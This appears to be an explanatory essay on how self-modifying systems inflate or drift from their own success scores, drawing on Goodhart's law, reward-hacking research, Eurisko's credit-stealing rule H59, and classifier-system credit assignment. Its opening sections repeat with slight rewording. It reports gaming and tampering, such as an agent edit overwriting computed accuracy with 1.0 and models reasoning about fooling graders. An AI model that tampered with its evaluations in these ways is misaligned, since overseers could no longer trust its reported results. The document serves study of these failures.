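# Self-assessed utility metrics in self-modifying systems: how rule-success records are gamed or drift

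## How a program scores its own rules, and how the score can part from the goal

A self-modifying system is a program that changes its own rules, memory, code or weights and then runs on the changed version. Eurisko, a well-known example from the 1980s, rewrote the heuristics it used to search for new ideas. Language-model agents from 2025 and 2026 rewrite their prompts, their stored lessons and the code that runs them. All such systems need a way to tell which changes helped, and many keep a record of how well each rule has done. Here, a "rule" is any reusable unit that the system scores and can change, such as a heuristic, a lesson in plain English, a skill or an edit to the code.

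The stored counts make up a rule's success record. A self-assessed metric is a score that the system computes from its own records or judgement and then uses to guide changes to itself. Such a metric is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, the designer of a theorem prover wants theorems, but the program works from scores that usually rise when it proves them. The scores can also rise for other reasons, and a program that keeps rewriting itself to raise them is quite likely to find some other ways to do so.

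### The scoring loop

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the general step as one function. An agent system Π works on a task, leaves a trajectory τ (the sequence of what it observed and did) and receives feedback r. A strategy f then produces the next system:

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

The feedback may come from the environment or from internal signals such as the model's own confidence. The weak points are r and how f uses it.

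A program that scores individual rules works in a loop. When a situation matches a rule's conditions, the rule fires, meaning that the program carries out the rule's action. (A written lesson "fires" when the harness, the code around a language model that gives it tools and memory, puts the lesson into the prompt.) This leads to an outcome, such as a test passing or a proof attempt failing. The program then does credit assignment, which means deciding how much credit or blame each rule that took part should get, and updates the rules' records accordingly. Later it reads the records to decide which rules to keep and change. It uses high-scoring rules more often and copies or varies them to make new ones, and it rewrites or deletes low-scoring rules. The loop then repeats with the changed set.

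The simplest score is successes divided by uses, s/n. A rule with 15 successes in 20 uses scores 0.75. Real systems adjust this fraction, for instance by discounting old results or by smoothing it so that a single success in one use does not outrank 90 successes in 100. The simple fraction is enough to show where the score depends on judgement.

The score can first diverge from the goal when something has to decide whether the agent succeeded. A proof checker leaves little room for error, but there is much more if a second language model judges from a transcript whether the agent did the job. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies judges of the second kind and uses the false-pass rate, the rate at which a judge passes work that failed, as a direct measure of how far the score has drifted from outcomes towards things like fluency.

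A person or a piece of code then has to divide the credit for a good result among the rules. Ten rules may have acted before the result arrived. If the program credits all ten, a rule that fires only when things are already going well will accumulate successes it didn't cause. If it credits only the last rule to act, the earlier rules that helped produce the result get no credit, and the program may delete them.

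In a self-modifying system, the counts that record a rule's success are ordinary data, often stored in the same memory or on the same disk as the parts the system is free to edit. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) splits the loop into execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation (passing material to later rounds), and treats each stage as a place where an edit can spoil the result. It opens with the example of a two-line edit, inside an otherwise harmless change, that overwrites the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

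### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or programs select for the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In the regressional form, the score M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting the cases with the highest M favors both high G and high noise, so G among the selected cases is predictably lower than M. The top-scoring rule is therefore probably good, but probably also lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate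 how far to discount the score. I don't think these claims conflict, because the discount corrects the estimate of G without identifying which high-scoring rules were lucky.

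## How a program scores its own rules, and how the score can part from the goal

A self-modifying system is a program that changes its own rules, memory, code or weights and then runs on the changed version. Eurisko, a well-known early example from the 1980s, rewrote the heuristics it used to search for new ideas. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 rewrite their prompts, their stored lessons and the code that runs them. All such systems need to tell which changes helped, and many do this by recording how well each rule has done. A "rule" here can be any reusable unit that the system scores and can change, such as a heuristic, a lesson in plain English, a skill or an edit to the code.

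The stored counts make up a rule's success record. A self-assessed metric is a score that the system computes from its own records or judgement and then uses to guide changes to itself. Such a metric is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, the designer of a theorem prover wants theorems, but the program works from scores that usually rise when it proves them. The scores can also rise for other reasons, and a program that keeps rewriting itself to raise them is quite likely to find ways of doing so that don't produce more theorems.

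### The scoring loop

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the general step as one function. An agent system Π works on a task, leaves a trajectory τ (the sequence of what it observed and did) and receives feedback r. A strategy f then produces the next system:

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

The feedback, r, may come from the environment or from internal signals such as the model's own confidence. The weak points are r and how f uses it.

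In a system that scores individual rules, a rule fires when its conditions match the situation and the program carries out its action. (A written lesson "fires" when the harness, the code around a language model that gives it tools and memory, puts the lesson into the prompt.) An outcome follows, such as a test passing or a proof failing to close. The program then does credit assignment, which means deciding how much credit or blame each rule gets, and updates the rules' records. Later it reads those records and uses the high-scoring rules more often, copies or varies them to make new rules, and rewrites or deletes the low-scoring ones. The process then repeats with the changed set of rules.

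The simplest score is successes divided by uses, s/n. A rule with 15 successes in 20 uses scores 0.75. Real systems adjust this fraction, for example by discounting old results, or by smoothing so that a rule with a single success in one use does not outrank a rule with 90 successes in 100. But the simple fraction is enough to show where judgement affects the score.

The score can first part from the goal in how success is judged. A proof checker leaves little room for error, but there is much more when a second language model reads a transcript and judges whether the agent did the job. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies such language-model judges. It uses the false-pass rate, the rate at which a judge passes failed work, as a direct measure of how far the score has shifted from tracking outcomes to tracking things like fluency.

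The program must also decide how to divide credit among its rules. Ten rules may have acted before a good result. If the program credits all ten, a rule that fires only when things are already going well will accumulate successes it did not cause. If it credits only the last rule to act, the earlier rules that helped make the result possible get no credit, and the program may delete them.

Something also has to write the record of each rule's successes. In a self-modifying system, these counts are ordinary data, often stored on the same disk as the parts the system is free to edit. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) divides the loop into execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation (passing material to later rounds), and treats each stage as a place where an edit can spoil the result. Its opening example is a two-line edit, inside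 an otherwise harmless change, that overwrites the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or programs select for it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the name covers.

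In the regressional form, the score M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting the cases with the highest M favors both high G and high noise, so G among the selected cases is predictably lower than M. A rule at the top of the table is probably both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, says this form seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. These views are compatible because the discount corrects the estimate of G but cannot show which high-scoring rules were lucky.

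Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship between the score and the goal that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme scores. For example, a program might score its rules by how few errors they raise. Among ordinary rules, a low error count goes with sound work, so selecting for it helps for a while. But the rule with the fewest errors may well be one that never does anything.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the system changes the score, or something correlated with it, without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that applies easily to rules. Good answers are often long because they are informative, so a learned grader may treat length as a sign of quality. A rule such as "write longer answers" will then earn a high score without making the answers better.

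The adversarial form needs a second party, an agent that has its own goals and acts with the score in mind. For example, a language-model agent that writes its own lessons and also marks its own tasks as solved or failed can raise a lesson's score by marking generously. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this form aside on the ground that the models it studied were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies. Models are now capable of such strategies, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects cases in which current models reason explicitly about how to fool the grader.

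*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum reply to the original version of the scheme, objects that the fourth category, "adversarial", is too broad to be of much use and (less confidently) that it refers to agents where the other categories are statistical. The second objection is a practical problem for rule scores, because a heuristic is a few lines of code and has no goals. A rule in Eurisko put its own name on other rules' discoveries without any intent to deceive. The mechanism is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal form in which something sets the number directly without affecting the goal. The adversarial label seems to fit better when the system being evaluated can plan. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) avoids the question of intent by treating reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, the part that turns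 behaviour into a score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, under which pushing the score too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, under which it does harm. The paper proves that which version applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between the score and the goal. If very large discrepancies are not too rare, selecting hard on the score can give worse results than not selecting at all.

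### Reward hacking, tampering, wireheading and drift

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without achieving the goal it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Write J_M(π) for what a way of behaving π earns on the score, and J_G(π) for what it is worth by the goal. The pair is hackable if some π and π′ exist with

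J_M(π) < J_M(π′) and J_G(π) > J_G(π′),

that is, if the score and the goal ever rank two behaviours in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal importance. If the score counts only two of the rooms, no reversal is possible, and the omission is harmless. If it counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic beats one that cleans both other rooms, which is the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues also prove a rather discouraging general result. Over all policies, including randomised ones, a pair escapes only when the two measures rank everything identically or one of them is constant. Harmless simplifications do exist when the set of possible behaviours is finite.

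This definition concerns what could happen under some search. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as an actual outcome, in which the optimised policy does worse on the true goal than the base policy it started from. This gives a natural test for a self-modifying system, which is whether the rewritten program does the real job worse than the old one. But the definition is stricter than common usage, which also counts a score that climbs while real performance stays the same.

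Tampering is reward hacking that alters the measurement, the record or the evaluator itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process, and explicitly excludes merely gaming a reward function. For example, a lesson that pads answers to raise their grade games the score, whereas an edit that makes the grader return "pass" tampers with it.

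Wireheading is the crudest form of tampering, in which the system sets its own reward directly. The word recalls 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a button and forgot to eat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an agent that assigns itself high reward "by fiat". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any manipulation of the measurement process. Under the narrower definition, a program that writes 1.0 into its accuracy field is wireheading. Deleting the hard test cases is a different kind of tampering, because the program still correctly calculates its accuracy on the cases that remain.

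Gaming and tampering are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A better-worded criterion doesn't help if the system can overwrite the result. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that gaming calls for a better specification of the objective, whereas wireheading calls for an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

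The border between gaming a score and tampering with it is not sharp, however. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, provided the effects show up in the state the function takes as input. Tampering would then be one more behaviour that the score ranks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that capable agents may degrade an evaluator without changing its code, by producing work that is harder to assess.

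Drift is a growing gap between score and goal that arises even though every entry in the record is accurate. Unlike in the cases above, no rule exploits anything. Drift can happen when the tasks change but old successes still count, or when the system keeps selecting rules that scored well by chance.

### A hundred rules that are all the same

Suppose a program has 100 rules, each of which truly succeeds half the time, and it tries each rule 20 times. Each rule has about a 2% chance of succeeding 15 or more times, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 88%. On average, the highest-scoring rule will succeed 15.46 times out of 20, or about 77% of the time.

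A system that promotes this rule will log an improvement from 50% to 77%, but nothing has improved, and the rule's next 20 uses should produce about ten successes. Each record is an accurate count of what happened. The error comes from picking the highest recorded success rate and treating it as an estimate of that rule's true success rate. Longer trials reduce the error but don't eliminate it. With 200 uses per rule, the best of the hundred would still show a success rate of around 59%.

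Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The optimizer's curse* that, in decision analysis, the chosen option should turn out to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are each worth exactly zero and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of one, so the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

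Rules in a real program do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the genuine fraction as s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of the true effects and e is the spread of the measurement error particular to each candidate. In the example above, s is zero, so none of the lead is genuine. If the true success rates instead vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 100 rules after 20 tries each should have a logged success rate of about 85% and a true rate of about 66%. Promoting it is the right decision, but the logged gain is more than double the real one.

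### Why self-modification makes the error worse

In a program that leaves its rules alone, further use corrects a lucky record. After 100 more uses, the 77% rule would stand at about 55%, and anyone reading the table would see that its early score was luck. Long before then, a self-modifying system may copy the rule, derive variants from it and delete the runners-up, which were just as good. If a copy starts with its parent's score, it also inherits the inflation. Manheim and Garrabrant note evolutionary selection as an important case of selection pressure because the states that come up next depend on those selected in the previous round.

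Repeated selection can even make a system worse. Hu and Tang consider a loop in which every proposed change is slightly and equally harmful, and the evaluation is too noisy to detect the harm. The loop accepts a change whenever the measured difference happens to be positive. If each change lowers real performance by one point and the loop accepts one in half of its rounds, then after 20 rounds performance has fallen by ten points, while the log shows ten gains and no losses. The derivation of this drift assumes fresh test items each round, and reusing the same items changes the dynamics. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, where language models rewrote their own instructions, the one loss they had predicted did not reappear, but the overstatement did. With 16 reused items, the final self-reported score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out tests, which play no part in selection.

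The mistake can also get into the evaluator, or into whatever trains the next version. Rogero recounts a mild case from OpenAI, in which a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona scored outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on it mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, until several models had the habit. Some designs deliberately let the evaluator change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system whose evaluators evolve along with its agents, but the system promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against an external anchor. Without such a check, the old scores would help choose the evaluator that then judges the rules those scores had favoured.

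In the longer runs that Wang and colleagues audited, the final best agent still contained some of the suspect edits from the first ten iterations. Inherited faults do not always compound, however. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a lineage of agents selected on a numeric grade and measured how often they reward-hacked on a family of programming tasks outside the selection benchmark. The rate fell from 55% in the first agent to 32% in the last one measured, though the experiment could not show which rewrites lowered it.

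## Eurisko: a rule that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries

An early case of a rule inflating its own record comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a system for discovering new concepts and heuristics in fields as different as number theory and chip design. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) describes heuristics as the informal, judgmental rules of thumb that underlie expert systems.

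Eurisko's predecessor, AM, rediscovered mathematical ideas such as prime numbers by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. But AM could not invent good new heuristics for the areas it discovered, and Lenat thought this was why it eventually failed. Eurisko was his attempt to run the same kind of search on the heuristics themselves.

### Rules stored as data

Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a data structure with named slots. The unit for set union, for example, had an IsA slot listing the classes it belonged to and a Worth slot containing 650. Heuristics were also units, with their code spread over many small slots that each had a fixed purpose. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, another held a fuller test of whether it did, and others held actions such as making a conjecture or defining a new concept.

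The small slots mattered because Eurisko made new heuristics by altering old ones. In Lenat's first attempts, a heuristic had two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and changing them at random almost always produced useless rules. Over six years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the altered rules worked much more often.

Since a heuristic was a unit like any other, one heuristic could inspect, copy or rewrite another just as it could a concept from number theory. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. This openness made it possible for the program to invent heuristics, but it also let rules alter the success records, because those were stored in slots too.

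Eurisko ran in three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games. The middle loop took a task from that topic's agenda, a list of things to try, each with a priority and the reasons for trying it. The inner loop chose heuristics that might help with the task and ran them. Every loop ended with a post-mortem. After a task, Eurisko checked how many heuristics had succeeded, how much time and memory they had used, and whether the task should go back on the agenda. After a single heuristic, it recorded only simple facts, such as the time taken and the new units created. Some heuristics also had slots that counted how often their conjecturing step had run and what fraction of those runs had ended in an error.

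Eurisko stored even this control loop as units so that the program could improve it. Lenat reports that its attempts always produced bugs.

The records affected which rules ran and which survived. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred a rule with higher Worth. It could also delete rules with low Worth. *Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981), the log of a run in March 1981, includes the code of a heuristic, H2, that did this. After a task that created new units, H2 looked up the units credited with creating them. If all of a creator's recorded applications had led to units that nobody had yet found a use for, and its Worth was 175 or less, H2 deleted that creator.

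### Worth and MyWorth

Units could have two scores, each from 0 to 1000. Worth measured how useful the thing a unit represented was in its own domain. MyWorth measured how useful the unit itself had been to Eurisko as a piece of data, for instance whether changes to it had been fruitful and how little computing time it had wasted.

Lenat's example is EnergyGun, a unit for a weapon in the Traveller war game, where each player spends a trillion credits designing a fleet of spaceships. Its two scores, Worth and MyWorth, both started at 500. Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, found nothing interesting, and lowered MyWorth to 400. Worth fell to 100 because many simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was invulnerable to energy guns. Almost all the ships then had that much armour, and the ones that carried energy guns kept losing.

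The two scores are harder to separate for a heuristic. A heuristic's job is to help Eurisko find things, so its usefulness in its domain is nearly the same as its usefulness to the program.

The battle records were accurate, but Eurisko drew the wrong lesson from some of them. It generalized the failure of energy guns into the heuristic that a weapon that cannot hit at all at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was good advice, but it explained the failure wrongly, because the main problem with energy guns was the armour, not their range.

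The usefulness of the scores also depended on how well the simulated battles represented the goal. When a ship was hit, the game's rules cut its crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit on the crew left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was content with such loopholes because his goal was to win the tournament, and Eurisko's fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982. The same scores would have been a misleading measure of good naval design.

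### How H59 reached a Worth of 999

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created for itself, quickly reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared. Lenat writes that he and his colleagues examined H59 with some excitement but could not at first see what made it so good. They eventually found out by monitoring it closely.

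H59 tampered with the success record by adding its name to real conjectures that other rules had found. Anyone who checked a sample of the discoveries credited to H59 would have found good conjectures.

Lenat does not explain how the rule arose, but his 1981 log shows that a very small accidental change could redirect credit. In that run, heuristics labelled the tasks they proposed with the name of the rule that should get the credit. H1, which suggested making more specialised versions of things that were only sometimes useful, had its own name written into its labelling code. At task 153 the program altered that code to make a new version of H1, which credited the tasks it proposed to H1-2, an earlier variant of H1 that had nothing to do with them. H59 differed by writing its own name, but in both cases the credit depended on which name the code put in the credit field.

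Other changes in the log affected the scores directly. One produced a heuristic that would write its estimate of a conjecture's value into Worth-2, a variant of the Worth slot that the program had made earlier in the run. Any rule reading the ordinary Worth slot would miss the estimate. The program seems to have altered its scoring code as haphazardly as it altered everything else.

H2, the deletion rule, would probably not have caught H59. It looked for creators whose results had all been useless, and H59 put its name only on conjectures that already had high Worth. H59 would have had no failures on its record, unlike the rules that did search for new ideas, which would have had many.

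High Worth could also reinforce itself. In the log, H1 set the Worth of each new conjecture partly from its own Worth. A heuristic with an inflated score and code like H1's would therefore have given its conjectures too much Worth, and H59 could then have put its name on those as well.

### A toy version of the update

Lenat's paper gives no formula for how credit changed a rule's Worth. The following update is an invented illustration and not Eurisko's method. Each time a rule gets credit for a discovery of value V, its Worth W moves a tenth of the way towards V:

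W′ = W + 0.1 × (V − W)

Take an honest rule that starts at 500 and makes discoveries worth 600 on average. Its score climbs and settles near 600, as it should. Now take a rule that also starts at 500 but finds nothing, and instead signs discoveries worth 1000 that other rules have made. After n signatures its score is

W = 1000 − 500 × 0.9ⁿ

| Signatures | Worth of the signing rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
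| 5 | 705 |
| 10 | 826 |
| 22 | 951 |
| 59 | 999 |

It passes the honest rule after three signatures and passes 950 after 22. The formula works correctly throughout, since it estimates the average value of the discoveries that have the rule's name on them, but the rule itself determines which discoveries those are.

Splitting the credit does not solve the problem. If two rules named on a discovery worth 1000 receive 500 each, the signing rule gets less than before, which is an improvement. But the rule that made the discovery also gets 500 instead of 1000, so it ranks below the honest rule whose finds are worth only 600. Because the signing rule attaches itself to the most valuable discoveries, the best discoverers lose the most.

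A better test would be to turn the suspect rule off for a while and count how many valuable conjectures the program still makes. Based on Lenat's description of H59, turning it off should not have changed the number. This test takes much more work than reading a name from a slot, especially in a program with hundreds of rules that can depend on one another.

### The protected layer

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he wrote into it. If he had added a check on the list of discoverers, for example, a random change could have disabled it. If a rule's score rose as a result, the higher score would have favored keeping the change.

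This access caused trouble beyond H59. When Lenat applied Eurisko to Lisp programming, it learned to overwrite part of the internal structure of atoms, the basic symbols of the language, and so could destroy the environment it was running in. He writes that this too was hard to stop once the program could do it.

Lenat's solution to the H59 problem was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He describes it in one sentence and does not list what the layer contained or report any test of it.

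Making the scoring code read-only would not have been enough to stop H59, which only needed to write its name in a list of discoverers. At least in the 1981 log, ordinary heuristics wrote names for credit as part of their normal work. To stop H59, the protected code would have had to record which rule was running when a conjecture appeared, then either fill in the discoverers itself or check each name against that record. The same question of what to put out of the system's reach came up decades later with agents that edited the code that measured them.

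### The rule against machine-made rules

Lenat reports a second bug, which he considered even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised" experiment, a heuristic appeared to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it as one of the first, so nobody had to fix the problem.

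The story has become neater in retelling. Kenyon, on his website, quotes a version by Richard Forsyth in which the rule was the first that Eurisko erased, and the program had arrived at it by comparing its own rules with human ones. Lenat's paper describes the rule as "one of the first" erased and does not explain where it came from.

The order of deletion was a matter of luck. Suppose Eurisko had 20 machine-made rules and deleted them in random order. On average, it would have deleted nine or ten others before deleting this rule. With 100 rules, it would have deleted about 50 others first.

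The rule's blanket judgement against machine-made rules might have been right more often than wrong, since Lenat's early attempts to have heuristics rewrite one another had mostly produced rubbish. But it would still have defeated the purpose of the program, which was to find the few new heuristics worth having. Protecting the scoring code wouldn't have prevented this, because deleting bad rules was a normal and necessary operation. A limit on how much a new and untested rule could do might have helped, and Eurisko did apply such a limit in another case.

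### How the records caught a bad change to H12

The heuristic H12 had a good record. Another heuristic was to generalise any operator that had been used successfully many times. Heuristics counted as operators, so Eurisko added a task to generalise H12. One of the rules applied in this task changed H12's quick test for relevance, a list of conditions joined by AND, by replacing AND with OR.

The new version, H12′, passed its quick test far more often because it needed only one of the conditions to hold. But it passed the full test of relevance no more often than before, and the quick test took about as long to run. Eurisko detected that the change had gained nothing and deleted H12′.

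Eurisko also tried to learn from the mistake by creating several heuristics, any of which would have prevented H12′ from surviving. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another was never to generalise the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most rules drawn from a single failure will be too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each new rule only some chance of taking effect and kept detailed records of how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second eventually became permanent. Lenat's log shows part of how Eurisko learned from mistakes. H2 ran a set of "hindsight" rules on each unit it was about to delete.

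H12′ and H59 each looked better than they were on one measure. H12′'s quick test indicated that the rule might be relevant much more often than it really was, and H59 listed itself as the discoverer of things it had not discovered. For H12′, Eurisko could compare the first measurement with a second, which the change to the quick test did not affect. But for H59, the list of discoverers was apparently the only evidence of which rule had discovered what, and H59 could write to it.

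The H12 records worked partly because counting how often a test passes does not require dividing credit among rules.

### How good the evidence is

Everything known in detail about H59 comes from one paragraph by Lenat, Eurisko's author. He does not print the rule's code, say how many conjectures it put its name on, or give before-and-after figures for the protected layer. He presents H59 as one example of the strange bugs that arose when Eurisko worked on heuristics. His reference to a generic type of manipulation suggests that he saw other cases, but he doesn't describe them.

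Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned at the time whether Lenat's published descriptions of AM matched what the program did. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a later collection, takes a milder view and attributes some of the critics' misunderstandings to the informal pseudocode Lenat used to describe AM. Lenat himself came to think AM's success looked rather like a fluke, because short pieces of Lisp correspond to useful mathematics unusually often.

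Eurisko's own share of its success is similarly in doubt. The tournament wins were public, but Lenat had reviewed the results after roughly every 12 hours of running, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%. The scores in those runs therefore included a good deal of human judgement. Lenat had also entered 146 units by hand to describe the game. In a wiki article on Eurisko, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox describe the need to enter so much material by hand for each new domain as a major limit on what the program could do.

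The H59 story is still plausible. Lenat had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing bug, and the 1981 log confirms that heuristics wrote credit labels and that random changes could alter them. It is unclear how large the effect was and how well the remedy worked.

For forty years, outsiders could not check Lenat's account against the source code, because he kept it to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found his old files in SAILDART, an online archive of Stanford computer files. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and notes that the papers had carefully avoided implementation details. Another programmer then got Eurisko running with almost no changes. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 provides the code and instructions for running it under Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp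 system Lenat used.

The instructions do not explain how the program updates Worth. The code printed in the 1981 log shows H2 deleting units with a Worth of 175 or less, but it includes no rule that raises a score. One hint that scores rose automatically is that H1's Worth went from 705 at task 143 to 707 at task 151, and the log prints no reason for the change. If increases were usually that small, a rule would have needed a great many credits to reach 999. H59 would have gained them by adding its name to every good conjecture.

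The exact update has to come from the recovered source, which may still not show what happened with H59. The files come from Lenat's Stanford account, but the long fleet-design runs took place on Xerox machines, so the surviving version could predate H59 or the protected layer Lenat added.

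## Classifier systems and PRODIGY: accurate records that still promoted bad rules

H59 reached the top of Eurisko's table because it could write to the record used to score it. Learning classifier systems and PRODIGY, which date from the same period, did not let rules change their scores. John Holland developed classifier systems at the University of Michigan from the 1970s, and a group at Carnegie Mellon built PRODIGY, a planning program, in the 1980s. Fixed code kept the scores in both, but both could still promote rules that made the system worse.

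### How a classifier system divides the reward

A classifier is a rule of the form "if the current state is in this set, take this action". Each rule has a strength, a number meant to measure how useful the rule is for getting reward. When several rules match the current state, the stronger ones are more likely to act. Strength also shapes the system's future rules, because a genetic algorithm periodically copies strong rules, swaps parts between the copies to make new rules, and drops weak ones.

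The reward often comes only after a long series of actions, so it is hard to tell which rule led to it. One older approach was to wait for a complete solution, then count every step on the solution path as right and every step off it as wrong. *Learning from Solution Paths* (Sleeman, Langley and Mitchell, 1982) reviewed four programs that learned in roughly this way. An accurate record could still mislead, because a step off the known path may lead to a different solution. LEX, a program that learned symbolic integration, therefore searched a little way beyond such a step before counting it against the rule that produced it.

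Classifier systems had no solution path to compare against, so Holland proposed the bucket brigade, in which reward passes backwards from rule to rule. A rule that acts gives up a fixed fraction b of its strength, called its bid, and the rule that acted just before it receives that amount. The last rule in the chain receives its share from the external reward. If rule i acts and rule j acts next, the update is

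Sᵢ′ = Sᵢ − b·Sᵢ + b·Sⱼ

In an example with b = 0.1 and a final reward of 500, three rules always act in the same order, and each starts with a strength of 100. After the first episode, the last rule has 100 − 10 + 50 = 140, and the other two still have 100 because each gave up 10 and received 10. After the second episode, the middle rule has 104. The first rule gains nothing until the third episode, when it reaches 100.4. Credit moves back one rule per episode, and if the reward stays constant, all three strengths eventually settle at 500.

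The method needs little computation and memory, since each update involves only two neighbouring rules and the system doesn't need a log of the episode. But a rule's strength then estimates how much the next rule will pass back to it, which can differ from the reward the system will get.

Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, compared the bucket brigade with a simpler scheme called profit sharing. Profit sharing waits until the reward p arrives and then gives the same kind of update to every rule that acted in the episode:

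Sᵢ′ = Sᵢ − b·Sᵢ + b·p

Under this scheme, a rule's strength is a running average of the rewards from episodes in which it took part, weighted toward recent episodes.

### A losing rule with a strength of 644

Grefenstette's test case was a decision tree with ten states and seven rules. Half the episodes lead to state E, where rule R6 earns 1000. The other half lead to state D, where the system must choose between R4 and R5. R5 leads to a reward of 300. R4 leads to state F, where R6 also matches but earns nothing.

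After 1000 episodes, with the genetic algorithm switched off, the rules had these strengths:

| Rule | Where it leads | Profit sharing | Bucket brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | from D to F, then to a reward of 0 | 4 | 644 |
| R5 | from D towards a reward of 300 | 300 | 300 |
| R6 | to 1000 from E, to 0 from F | 999 | 531 |

R4 always led to a loss, but under the bucket brigade it looked more than twice as good as R5. The entries contained no mistakes. R6 had a high strength because it often won from E, and it paid R4 based on that strength, regardless of which state R4 had left it to act in.

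With those final strengths, the system would choose R4 about 68% of the time. It averaged 526 out of a possible 650 per episode over the whole run, while the profit-sharing version averaged 628. Grefenstette pointed out that a genetic algorithm would prolong the damage. It would be more likely to copy R4 than R7, the rule that finishes the 300-point route, and would delete R7 first if it needed space.

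Profit sharing still gives too much credit to rules that act only when things are already going well. It also depends on where episodes begin and end. If a chess program received a reward for each capture, a quiet move that prepared a later capture would get no credit for it when another capture came first, because that reward would end the episode. Grefenstette suggested treating the whole game as the episode in chess. He also warned that profit sharing might not extend well to systems in which many rules act at once.

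His own system, RUDI, used both scores, but neither determined which rules survived. RUDI kept a population of 50 rule lists and tested each complete list on 20 randomly chosen tasks. The lists that earned more reward left more offspring. Within a list, profit-sharing strength decided which rule acted. RUDI used bucket-brigade strength only to sort the list. Rules that often act in sequence end up with similar bucket-brigade strengths, so sorting placed them next to each other and made offspring more likely to inherit them as a group. An inflated strength like R4's did no harm when used only for sorting.

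Grefenstette tested the systems on a grid of 288 states. Each task took eight decisions, and the best final states gave a reward of 1000. After training, he tested the best list from each run on 1000 more episodes. The results are averages over five runs.

| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| RUDI | 943 |
| Whole lists, profit sharing, no sorting | 791 |
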